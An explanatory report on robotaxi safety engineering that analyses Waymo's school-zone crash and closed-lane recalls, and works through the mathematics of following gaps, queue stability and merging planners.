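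Even at 15 mph, the car would probably have stopped in time. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. This car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less before contact, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so it would have stopped short of the girl if she had appeared at the same distance ahead. This holds for any reaction time and braking rate, provided they are the same at both speeds.

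The crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) after the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 miles an hour. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That may be right, but a car accelerating gently gets from 15 to 17 miles an hour in about 4 metres, so it could have left the slower zone legally. The NTSB's account does not give the car's speed inside that zone.

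A careful driver would have slowed to about 10 miles an hour, and the planner should have done the same. Waymo's car was already 8 miles an hour under the posted limit, and a robotaxi that crawled past every parked car in a city would obstruct traffic. But this was only 30 metres of road, roughly the length of five queuing vehicles, at school drop-off time with children in view. Passing the queue takes 4 seconds at 17 miles an hour and 6.7 at 10, so slowing down would have added 2.7 seconds. No practical speed removes the danger, since a car at 10 miles an hour will still hit a child who runs out two metres ahead. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

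### Ranking the goals wrongly

An automated car's software can set the wrong priorities even when the hazard is in plain view. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in an alley hit a telephone pole at 8 miles an hour. According to Engadget, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score and so gave too little weight to avoiding a collision with it.

In a clearer case, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely.

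Suppose a planner multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by a penalty and picks the path with the lowest total. On a freeway, a truck is drifting towards the robotaxi. Staying in the lane carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 100, so that path scores 2. Moving over means driving between cones, and the software assigns only a 30 per cent probability that they mark a closed lane. If entering a closed lane has a penalty of 5, moving over scores 1.5, so the planner sends the car into the roadworks.

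Engineers could fix this by improving perception, because at 60 per cent confidence the score for moving over rises to 3. Or they could raise the penalty to 20, which makes the score 6 even at 30 per cent confidence. But if stray cones beside an open lane also produce a 30 per cent reading, the heavier penalty will make the car stay in its lane when its chance of a collision there is 5 per cent and the next lane is free. These numbers are invented, and nobody can simply read such penalties off a learned planner, but any planner has to make the same trade-off.

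### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo knew that roadworks would be difficult when it opened its freeway service in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, named construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways.

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes what followed. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into scheduled freeway roadworks, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of and response to closures.

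On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a Bay Area construction zone that month, told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars.

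The recall filing joins the two causes, wrong priorities and unrecognised roadworks, with "and/or", so it does not show how many of the seven cars had each defect. To address both, new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Slowing down is the most robust of these changes because the software does not have to be certain. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It began the update on June 16 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car had the new software.

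The failures came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, the period in which three cars were involved in the November 5 event on US Route 101. According to Tiền Phong, the cars had failed to recognise lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. This suggests that recognition was still a large part of the problem. On November 6 Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive on freeways, but three more cars entered a coned-off work area on November 9.

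The Interstate 280 incident, also on November 6, involved no cones. Police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police anyway. Rivers reports that the Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder. A list of objects might show a few slow cars with usable space beside them. The officers were closing the road by the way they drove, and a planner can respect that closure only if the software represents what their driving means or holds back when the behaviour ahead makes no sense.

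California imposed its freeway ban five days later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations. Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall on November 19. The recall covered 4,488 cars and did not include a final remedy.

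According to the company, none of these closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. The two recalls list 24 events, and 18 of them happened on just four days if the eight autumn incidents include the cars of November 5. On each of those days, several cars with the same software apparently met similar closures and made similar mistakes, so it would be wrong to count the events as 24 independent errors. The weeks without events are not reassuring either, because the cars may not have met the kind of closure they misread.

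### What a reviewer should ask for

Regulators and independent assessors should ask for separate results for perception, prediction and priority-setting, with results in dense traffic reported on their own.

To judge perception, it is more useful to know how long the software misses a person or vehicle inside the car's stopping distance than what share of objects it detects. Ten missed frames in a thousand do little harm if they are scattered, but at ten frames a second, ten in a row mean the software misses a pedestrian for a full second. The company should report both the length of these misses and phantom braking per 1,000 miles for the same software version, because it can improve either figure by letting the other get worse. It should also show what the software retains when something blocks the view. One test is to have an actor in police uniform stop the car, hide the actor behind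 a bus for 5, 15 and 30 seconds, and check that the car stays where it is.

The company should also inject perception errors into its own planner. The simulated crossings above suggest that it should put the error in every test run, pair each run with an otherwise identical one without the error, try errors in both directions, and place a car close behind.

For prediction, the reviewer can check whether the software's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gave 1,000 drivers a 10 per cent chance of cutting in, about 100 of them should have done so. If 200 did, the planner has been leaving too little room. The overall average can look right even when forecasts for crowded merges are badly wrong, so the company should break the figures down by gap size and speed. For road users who are still hidden, the reviewer should ask what speed the planner chooses beside a queue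 or a row of parked vans, with and without children in view, and work out the stopping distance at that speed, rather than accept figures on how hard the car brakes once someone appears.

Tests of the software's priorities need scenes in which two goals conflict. For example, a closed lane might be the only way around a drifting truck, or an officer might hold the car at a green light. Engineers can replay the closed-lane scene while gradually lowering the software's confidence that the lane is closed, and report the confidence level at which the car drives through the cones. The reviewer can then judge whether that level is acceptable and ask for the test to be repeated after every change to the planner.

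When a company reports a failure, its logs should show whether the closure, the flood or the officer was on the object list when the planner chose its path. An "and/or" explanation is acceptable in the first days of an investigation, but the company should be able to give the cause of each event before the cars return to the road. It should then rerun the old events on the new software, along with closures that its engineers did not use to develop the fix, including some marked only by patrol cars.

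## Following other cars in a queue

Much of a robotaxi's work in dense traffic is following the car in front. It needs to leave enough room to stop if that car brakes, and to respond smoothly so that it doesn't make a slowdown worse for the drivers behind. A car can do well at one of these and badly at the other.

### How much room to leave

The best-known rule for the gap comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the legal duty of care into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under RSS, the automated car should never cause a crash and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS does not aim for absolute safety, which the paper concedes is impossible because a car with traffic on every side cannot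 stop the others from driving into it.

In a single lane, this means leaving room for a bad but believable case. The car ahead brakes hard. The robotaxi takes a moment to respond, happens to be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes at only a moderate rate. The minimum gap *d* is the distance the robotaxi covers before it stops, minus the distance the car ahead covers:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

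Here *v* is the robotaxi's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *ρ* is the robotaxi's response time. While responding, the robotaxi might accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it will brake at a rate of at least *b*. *B* is the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles an hour), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The robotaxi speeds up to 11 metres per second and covers 5.25 metres while responding, then needs another 15.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 6.25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 14.1 metres, whereas a driver following one second behind leaves 10. The rule is easier to meet in a slow queue, requiring 7.1 metres at 6 metres per second and 23 metres at 14 metres per second.

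The proof that the rule works follows the two cars through time. While the gap is at least *d*, the cars are not touching. If the gap falls below *d*, the robotaxi must accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is at least *d* again or the robotaxi has stopped. Since *d* is exactly the distance this response needs, the robotaxi cannot reach the car ahead before then, and the same argument applies the next time the gap falls below *d*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the same rule, proving as a theorem from a model of the two cars that the rear car is safe.

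The theorem applies only if the assumed values hold, and the gap depends heavily on them. Changing one value at a time in the example gives these results.

| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1 m |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 7.9 m |
| The robotaxi always brakes at 8 m/s² or harder | 6.6 m |
| The robotaxi takes 1 second to respond | 22.8 m |
| The car ahead might stop instantly | 20.4 m |

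Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a robotaxi cannot determine how good the brakes of the car ahead are. If it assumes the worst, it has to allow for every moving car stopping instantly, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake, but doesn't set their values. A company can therefore truthfully say that its planner follows both RSS and IEEE 2846 whether it keeps a gap of 6.6 or 22.8 metres. A reviewer needs the values and the evidence for them. The company's cars constantly record other cars braking, so it can report how often one braked harder than *B*, and how often its own car took longer than *ρ* to respond.

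### When another driver takes the gap

A gap of 14.1 metres can tempt a driver in the next lane to cut in. A car 4.5 metres long that moves into the middle of the gap leaves 4.8 metres between itself and the robotaxi. The other driver has probably broken a different RSS rule, which forbids reckless cut-ins, but the robotaxi still has to respond.

If the robotaxi follows the single-lane rule literally, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared after its half-second response. After 0.7 seconds of braking, it has slowed to 7.1 metres per second, and the gap is long enough for that speed. The passenger feels a jolt, and the driver behind sees brake lights for no obvious reason.

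Easing off is usually better than braking hard. If the robotaxi slows at 1 metre per second squared until it is going 1.5 metres per second slower than the other car, it restores the required gap in about four seconds and loses only half as much speed. Until then, though, it is too close. If the other driver braked at 8 metres per second squared at the start of those four seconds, the robotaxi would hit that car at about 4 miles an hour, even if it braked equally hard half a second later. The planner should therefore ease off when the other car is moving steadily and the road beyond it is clear, and brake hard if the other car's brake lights come on or a stopped queue is visible ahead.

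Falling back after another car cuts in delays the passenger very little, so keeping other drivers out is a weak reason to shorten the gap. Each cut-in pushes the robotaxi back by one car length plus the other driver's gap, about 14.5 metres in total, which takes 1.5 seconds to cover at 10 metres per second. Ten cut-ins would add 15 seconds to a trip. Longer gaps have a larger effect on the road as a whole. At the same speed, a lane in which every car kept a 14.1-metre gap would carry about 1,900 cars an hour, against 2,500 with one-second gaps.

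### How a slowdown grows

Suppose the car ahead slows a little and then recovers. By the time the robotaxi matches its speed, the gap has shrunk, and to win the space back the robotaxi has to go slower still for a while. If it overdoes this, the car behind it has a bigger slowdown to deal with. A simple controller for following another car sets

acceleration = *p*(*g* − *s* − *hv*) + *q*(*u* − *v*)

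where *g* is the gap, *s* is the gap the car keeps when stopped, and *h* is the time gap it aims for, in seconds. The constant *p* determines how strongly the car corrects its spacing, and *q* how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead.

To see whether a slowdown grows, let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall in a steady wave with a frequency of *ω* radians per second. The robotaxi's speed then rises and falls at the same frequency but by a different amount. The gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*, so differentiating the controller's equation once removes it:

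*v*″ + (*q* + *ph*)*v*′ + *pv* = *qu*′ + *pu*

Let *G* be the size of the robotaxi's wave divided by the size of the wave ahead. Then

*G*² = (*p*² + *q*²*ω*²) / ((*p* − *ω*²)² + (*q* + *ph*)²*ω*²)

The queue has string stability if *G* is never more than 1. Multiplying out, cancelling *p*² and dividing by *ω*² turns this into *ω*² + *p*²*h*² + 2*pqh* − 2*p* ≥ 0. The slowest waves are the hardest to damp, because *ω*² is then almost zero and does not help. Dropping it and dividing by *p* leaves the condition

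*ph*² + 2*qh* ≥ 2

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the research on this problem and gives a more general condition that reduces to the same formula.

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, a two-second gap gives 2.4, which is stable. A one-second gap gives 1.1, which is unstable, so each car enlarges any wave that takes longer than about 21 seconds to repeat. The wave that grows most repeats every 35 seconds and grows by 5.6 per cent at each car, reaching 1.7 times its original size after ten cars and about five times after thirty. With a two-second gap, ten cars would shrink the same wave to a little over half its size.

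This controller needs a time gap of at least 1.7 seconds to be stable. If the car stops 2 metres behind the one ahead, the RSS gap of 14.1 metres at 10 metres per second corresponds to a time gap of 1.2 seconds. A robotaxi could therefore satisfy the safety rule and still make the queue behind it worse. Developers can make the controller stable at a one-second gap by raising *q* to 0.95, but the car will then react more sharply to small errors in its measurement of the other car's speed. The derivation also leaves out delays in sensing and braking, which make stability harder to achieve.

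The formula assumes that all cars behave alike, but real drivers differ. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that rule-based models of car-following capture important overall patterns but poorly reproduce the variation between individual drivers. The effect therefore has to be measured on real roads.

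### What happened on tracks and freeways

Human drivers fail the stability test too. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues had 22 people drive round a single-lane circular track, and a steady flow turned into a stop-and-go jam without a bottleneck. Human traffic may be fairly close to stable, however. *NOVA* (2026) fitted a car-following law to recorded traffic and obtained a stability ratio of 1.06. Disturbances grow when the ratio is above 1, but the fitted law amplified only waves that took more than about 39 seconds to repeat.

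Commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap while a human steers and watches the road, is often worse. For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed plan. They then fitted the controller above, with an added delay, to each model at its shortest and longest gap settings. Every fitted controller was unstable. The stability condition requires a value of at least 2, and theirs were between 0.3 and 0.9, even ignoring delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds.

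Gunter and colleagues confirmed the result with a convoy of seven identical cars following a lead car at 50 mph, each at its shortest gap setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, the 6 mph slowdown grew by about 23 per cent at each car and reached 25 mph at the last. That car fell below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off, and the driver had to take over. They cautioned that human drivers, whom they had not tested, might still do worse.

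Korbmacher and colleagues conclude from their review that commercial systems often do worse than human drivers at keeping traffic stable. They blame manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond. In a 2019 trial they describe, seven cars with cruise control and lane centring tried to drive in line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision. A robotaxi can avoid these faults because its sensors can often detect traffic beyond the car in front, but its developers have to make keeping traffic smooth behind it an explicit goal.

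An automated car can even reduce stop-and-go waves in a queue. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the ring experiment with 21 cars on a 260-metre circle and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. A stop-and-go wave appeared after 79 seconds. They then switched one car to a controller that held a constant speed close to the traffic's average and slowed only when safety required it. It let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then used the gap to absorb the next slowdown.

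At a setting of 7.5 metres per second, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds fell from 3.31 to 0.64 metres per second. Heavy braking fell from 8.58 events per car per kilometre to 0.12, and the ring carried 14 per cent more traffic. When the team raised the setting to 8 metres per second, faster than the traffic could go, the wave returned. In another run, a trained driver followed the same strategy and halved the variation in speed, so the benefit does not depend on automation. The strategy is also easier on a ring with one lane, because no other car can move into the gap.

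The CIRCLES project tested traffic smoothing on an open road in November 2022, with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, a central program sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and software in each car overrode its cruise control. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras to follow one of these cars through a single traffic wave on the four-lane freeway. The variance of speeds among the cars up to 400 metres behind it was 52 per cent lower than among those ahead. Because variance is a squared measure, the typical swing in speed was about 31 per cent smaller.

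The waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car. The average variance over the 1,400 metres behind it was 5 per cent higher than over the same distance in front. If a lane holds 40 cars per kilometre, 600 metres contains 24 cars, so roughly 4 per cent of the cars in every lane would have to drive this way to smooth the whole queue. That is close to the figure of about 5 per cent in Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* reports that traffic density fell by 8 per cent during the trial, but ordinary variation between mornings could cause a change that large.

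The Nashville method would be hard to use on city streets. The driver could switch the controller on only above 20 miles an hour, and it could switch off when another car cut in closely. The driver then had to rebuild the gap by hand.

Evidence from city streets is thin. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compared the first car behind an automated leader with the first car behind a human one, using the ratio of the follower's accelerations to the leader's. Drivers behind a human leader damped disturbances slightly better. Most of the lines in the data had only two cars and few had an automated leader, so the finding only justifies further testing. A robotaxi company could find out whether its own car damps speed changes by running the convoy test at city speeds. The lead car would vary its speed between 8 and 10 metres per second over periods of 20 to 60 seconds, and engineers would compare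 the speed variation of the car directly ahead of the robotaxi with the robotaxi's own. They should repeat the test with another car cutting in.

### Why people drive into the back of automated cars

When one car runs into another from behind, the rear driver is usually at fault, and RSS likewise gives the front car no duty to the car behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that a duty to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind could conflict with the front car's duty to brake for the car ahead, and engineers could then no longer check cars one pair at a time. An automated car can therefore obey RSS and still brake at full force with a van two metres behind it.

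Suppose a driver follows a robotaxi at 10 metres per second with a one-second gap, takes 1.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver stops about 2 metres short of the robotaxi if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but hits it at 7 metres per second (16 miles an hour) if it brakes at 8. The driver can avoid a collision only if the robotaxi brakes no harder than about 4.8 metres per second squared.

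People react sooner when they can see the reason for braking, such as a red light or a queue. A robotaxi may surprise the driver behind by stopping for a pedestrian the driver can't see, for an obstacle that isn't there, or out of caution where most people would keep going. If the driver then takes 1.7 seconds to react, the 10-metre gap is too short even for the gentle stop. A similar crash happens at low speed when a robotaxi hesitates before turning at a junction. The driver behind looks sideways, sees a gap in the traffic, assumes the robotaxi has gone, and drives into the back of the robotaxi.

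A robotaxi's caution can also lead to crashes between other cars. A long gap attracts cut-ins, and each one may make the robotaxi brake. If the cars behind amplified slowdowns as strongly as those in Gunter's convoy, the dip in speed of 2.9 metres per second after the cut-in described above would bring the sixth car behind almost to a halt. If a collision happened there, the crash report would probably not mention the robotaxi.

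The planner can reduce the danger by considering the gaps in front and behind together. If the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the robotaxi responds in half a second, the robotaxi needs about 9 metres in front to avoid braking harder than 4.8 metres per second squared, the most the driver behind can manage. The RSS gap of 14.1 metres is enough, but if a cut-in leaves only 4.8 metres, the robotaxi would have to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared. When a car is close behind, there is therefore an extra reason to rebuild the gap in front, and to do so gently.

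A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in 6.25 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and in 12.5 metres if it brakes at 4, so the software has to recognise a hazard about 0.6 seconds earlier to brake gently. When a child runs out from between parked vans, the software can't recognise the hazard that early. The robotaxi should then brake as hard as possible, even if the car behind hits it, because seat belts and bodywork protect the people in both cars.

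Even when the other driver was at fault in a rear-end crash, the company should use its logs to check how hard the robotaxi braked, how close the car behind was, and when the hazard first became detectable. If the robotaxi could have started braking a second earlier and braked half as hard, the developers have a problem to fix.

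## Merging and crossing when nobody leaves a gap

A robotaxi in a queue mostly has to respond to the car in front, but when it merges into a queue or turns across one, its progress depends on how other drivers respond to it. Many drivers change lanes or brake lightly when they notice a car accelerating up an on-ramp. Schoellig, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, regards such interactions as the bottleneck in autonomous driving (TUM, 2025).

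Simple planners do not account for how other drivers respond to the robotaxi. They predict where every other road user will go, then look for a path that avoids all the predicted paths. Researchers call this design predict-then-plan. It works on an open road, where the robotaxi's choices barely affect anyone else. In a crowded merge, the planner has to account for what the other driver will do once the robotaxi starts to move across, and its prediction does not cover that.

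### Why every gap looks too small

Suppose the next lane is moving at 3 metres per second and has a 12-metre gap between two cars. The robotaxi is 5 metres long and travelling at the same speed, so in the middle of the gap it would have 3.5 metres at each end. That is slightly more than the 3.2 metres given by the minimum-gap formula for following another car at this speed.

The planner cannot be sure that the two cars will hold their speed. If it allows for an error of 1 metre per second, either car might be 1 metre closer than predicted after one second, and the margin could be gone after 3.5 seconds. The merge takes 4 seconds, so the planner rejects it, and gets the same result each time it repeats the calculation. It would need a gap of 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 metres, which few drivers leave in a crawling queue, so the robotaxi waits until the traffic thins.

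Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 as the "freezing robot" problem, in work on robots moving among pedestrians. Once the surroundings reach a certain complexity, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious forecasts for all the moving obstacles together block every route.

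Better forecasts would solve the problem in the example. If the planner could cut its allowance to 0.5 metres per second, a 4-second merge would use only 2 of the 3.5 metres.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) proves that forecasting alone fails in a dense enough crowd. Even if the robot knows exactly which path each person will take, those paths occupy space in a fixed area, so the penalty for the best route around them grows without limit as the number of people rises. Uncertainty only increases the penalty. The same problem arises in a queue of cars. Drivers who keep two seconds apart at 3 metres per second leave 6 metres, which would give the robotaxi half a metre at each end, and knowing exactly where everyone will be does not lengthen the gap. People merge into queues like this every day because other drivers let them in.

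### Expecting the other driver to yield

Suppose the planner assumes that the driver behind the 12-metre gap will ease off when the robotaxi moves across. The driver takes a second to react and then slows at 0.5 metres per second squared, which widens the gap by 2.25 metres over the remaining three seconds, to 14.25 metres. The planner still keeps 4 metres at each end to allow for error. That leaves 6.25 metres for a 5-metre car, so the planner accepts the merge, as long as the robotaxi drops back about a metre on the way in.

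If the driver ignores the robotaxi and holds a steady speed, the merge still works, with 2.5 metres to spare behind the robotaxi. If the driver speeds up by 1 metre per second to close the gap, the two cars touch after about 2.8 seconds. If one driver in ten did this, a robotaxi that attempted 20 such merges a day would meet two such drivers a day.

The planner therefore has to keep the option of returning to its own lane. After 1.5 seconds, a yielding driver is going 0.25 metres per second slower than before and a driver closing the gap is going 1 metre per second faster, a difference that radar can measure. If the driver is closing the gap, the robotaxi can steer back, unless the car behind it in its own lane has already moved up.

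Splitting the merge in two is safer still. In the first two seconds, the robotaxi moves up to the lane line without crossing it. Crossing takes another two seconds, so the allowance for error is now only 2 metres at each end, and a gap of 9 metres is enough whether or not the other driver has yielded. Human drivers do the same when they nudge towards a gap. Nudging also tends to show what the other driver intends, unlike waiting in the middle of the lane.

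Trautman built the expectation of cooperation into the forecast itself. He starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − *α* exp(−*d*²/2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room people keep, and *α* sets how strongly they avoid each other. With *α* = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.4 at a distance of *h* and nearly 1 beyond 3*h*. This makes collisions between the robot and a person very improbable, leaving combinations of paths in which one or both make room. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

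He tested the method in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version.

Trautman warned against fixing the robot's path and then forecasting how everyone else will adapt to it. A planner built this way works as if the robot could move the crowd at will, and he called the resulting robot overaggressive. Forecasting the robot's and people's paths together starts from the expectation that people make room, but if someone keeps coming, their movement eventually outweighs that expectation and the robot goes around them. His robot moved among pedestrians in a cafeteria, though, and a car has less time to change its plan.

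### Planners that account for reactions

Researchers have since tried several versions of this idea on simulated cars. The useful tests are closed-loop, meaning the software's actions change what happens next in the simulation.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction and planning in one loop. The planner produces many candidate manoeuvres by randomly varying its current plan. For each candidate, a network trained on recorded driving generates several possible responses from the surrounding cars, one short movement at a time. The planner weights these responses by their likelihood to calculate the probability of a collision, then adds a penalty for that risk to the penalties for leaving the route or driving at the wrong speed. It averages the candidates, giving far more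 weight to those with low total penalties, carries out the first step of the result and repeats the process.

This planner nudges without an explicit rule for it. When a candidate plan edges towards the lane line, the network's forecasts split more clearly into the other driver yielding or refusing. A plan usually scores better when its forecasts are clear, so nudging scores well whenever the other driver's intention is in doubt.

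The team compared the planner with four simpler ones that used the same prediction network and search method. They ran each scenario 20 times in the nuPlan simulator, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Planner | Lane merges completed | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts first, then plans | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
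| Predicts reactions to its previous plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Predicts the single likeliest reaction to each candidate | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicts several reactions but keeps their probabilities fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| Full method | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The cautious predict-then-plan version completed half as many merges as the full method and still crashed in two of 20 on-ramp runs. The middle three versions crashed more often on the ramp because they assumed the approaching car would yield, the same failure as Trautman's overaggressive robot.

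The samples are small, however. A planner that crashed in 10 per cent of on-ramp merges would complete 20 runs without a collision about one time in eight. The merge rates also don't fit the stated 20 runs, since 37.5 per cent of 20 is 7.5, though all five rates would fit 16 runs.

Game-theoretic planners treat the other drivers as decision-makers too. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The planner in *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with five predicted paths for each nearby car and 128 possible paths for the automated one. It then re-weights each car's paths in turn, according to how well they would go given the current weights of the other cars' paths. A path's score, *R*, falls for collisions and near misses and rises for progress and comfort. The planner multiplies the path's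 weight by exp(*cR*), where *c*, between 0 and 1, is its confidence in its model of that driver. It runs ten rounds of this re-weighting.

The confidence term, *c*, accounts for drivers who don't behave as the game predicts. At each step the software checks whether the other car's movement better fits the game's forecast or the original one, and adjusts *c* accordingly. If a path scores one point less than a rival, its weight relative to that rival falls each round to 37 per cent of its previous value when *c* is 1, and to 82 per cent when *c* is 0.2. When a driver doesn't respond as the game predicts, *c* therefore falls and the planner moves back towards the caution of ordinary predict-then-plan.

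Whether game-theoretic planning helps depends on how the other cars drive. Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners on 30 difficult lane changes, ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic, and scored them out of 100. When a learned model trained to imitate people drove the other cars, the game-theoretic planner scored 70.0, against 63.4 for a simpler planner that chose from the same kinds of path but assumed that every other car would hold its speed. When the other cars followed the simulator's standard car-following rule, the simpler planner scored higher, 84.1 to 81.2. It also scored higher in ordinary driving among the learned drivers, 89.5 to 86.5. Mustafa and colleagues object to game theory more broadly, because people aren't consistently rational and the computation grows rapidly with the number of cars.

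A third approach is to train the driving software on interaction directly, because recorded traffic never reacts to the software's mistakes. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared a model trained only on recordings with one trained in a simulation whose traffic did react. At a dense junction in Frankfurt, with a new plan every half second, the model trained on recordings collided in 14.0 per cent of six-second runs. The model trained in simulation collided in 5.8 per cent, which would still make it unusable on a road. With a single plan for all six seconds, both collided in fewer than 1.5 per cent. Frequent replanning led to more collisions because each new plan starts from a position slightly further from anything in the recordings.

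Driving skills learned in one kind of negotiation may not carry over to another. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combined a policy learned at junctions with model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of the path, and then applied the combination to highway merging without retraining. Two planners built on this control method merged without failure in light and moderate traffic, but succeeded in only 83.3 to 87.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts at the hardest level. The learned speed adjustments suited junctions but could interfere with finding the best moment to merge.

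None of these results shows which method a robotaxi company should choose, because the ranking depends on how the simulated drivers behave. A company that presents merging results should therefore describe how its simulated drivers behave, and include some who never yield and some who speed up to close a gap.

### How bold should the car be?

Every planner of this kind has a setting, explicit or learned, for how much to rely on other people making room. The game-theoretic planner shows the trade-off between progress and safety. In one set of ordinary driving scenarios, it started with a very cautious path that scored 47 out of 100 for progress. After ten rounds, its progress score had risen to 87, while its score for keeping a safe time to collision had fallen from 97.5 to 95 and its score for avoiding collisions had fallen from 99.3 to 98.9.

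Too much caution also causes problems for other drivers. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reports that in March 2026, residents of the Californian city saw Waymo cars repeatedly stop partway through a right turn at one junction, and drivers behind had to change lanes to get past. The cause is not publicly known. In Miami, after a stopped robotaxi held up at least a dozen cars in January, county commissioner Roberto Gonzalez said that Waymo must fix "vehicles freezing in the middle of traffic" before any deployment.

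Hesitation can also make it harder to get moving again. Caltech reports that Trautman noticed passers-by generally ignored a robot that moved with purpose but started to harass one that paused, and that the paused robot sometimes could not get going again. Similarly, drivers who learn that a robotaxi always gives way have a reason to go first.

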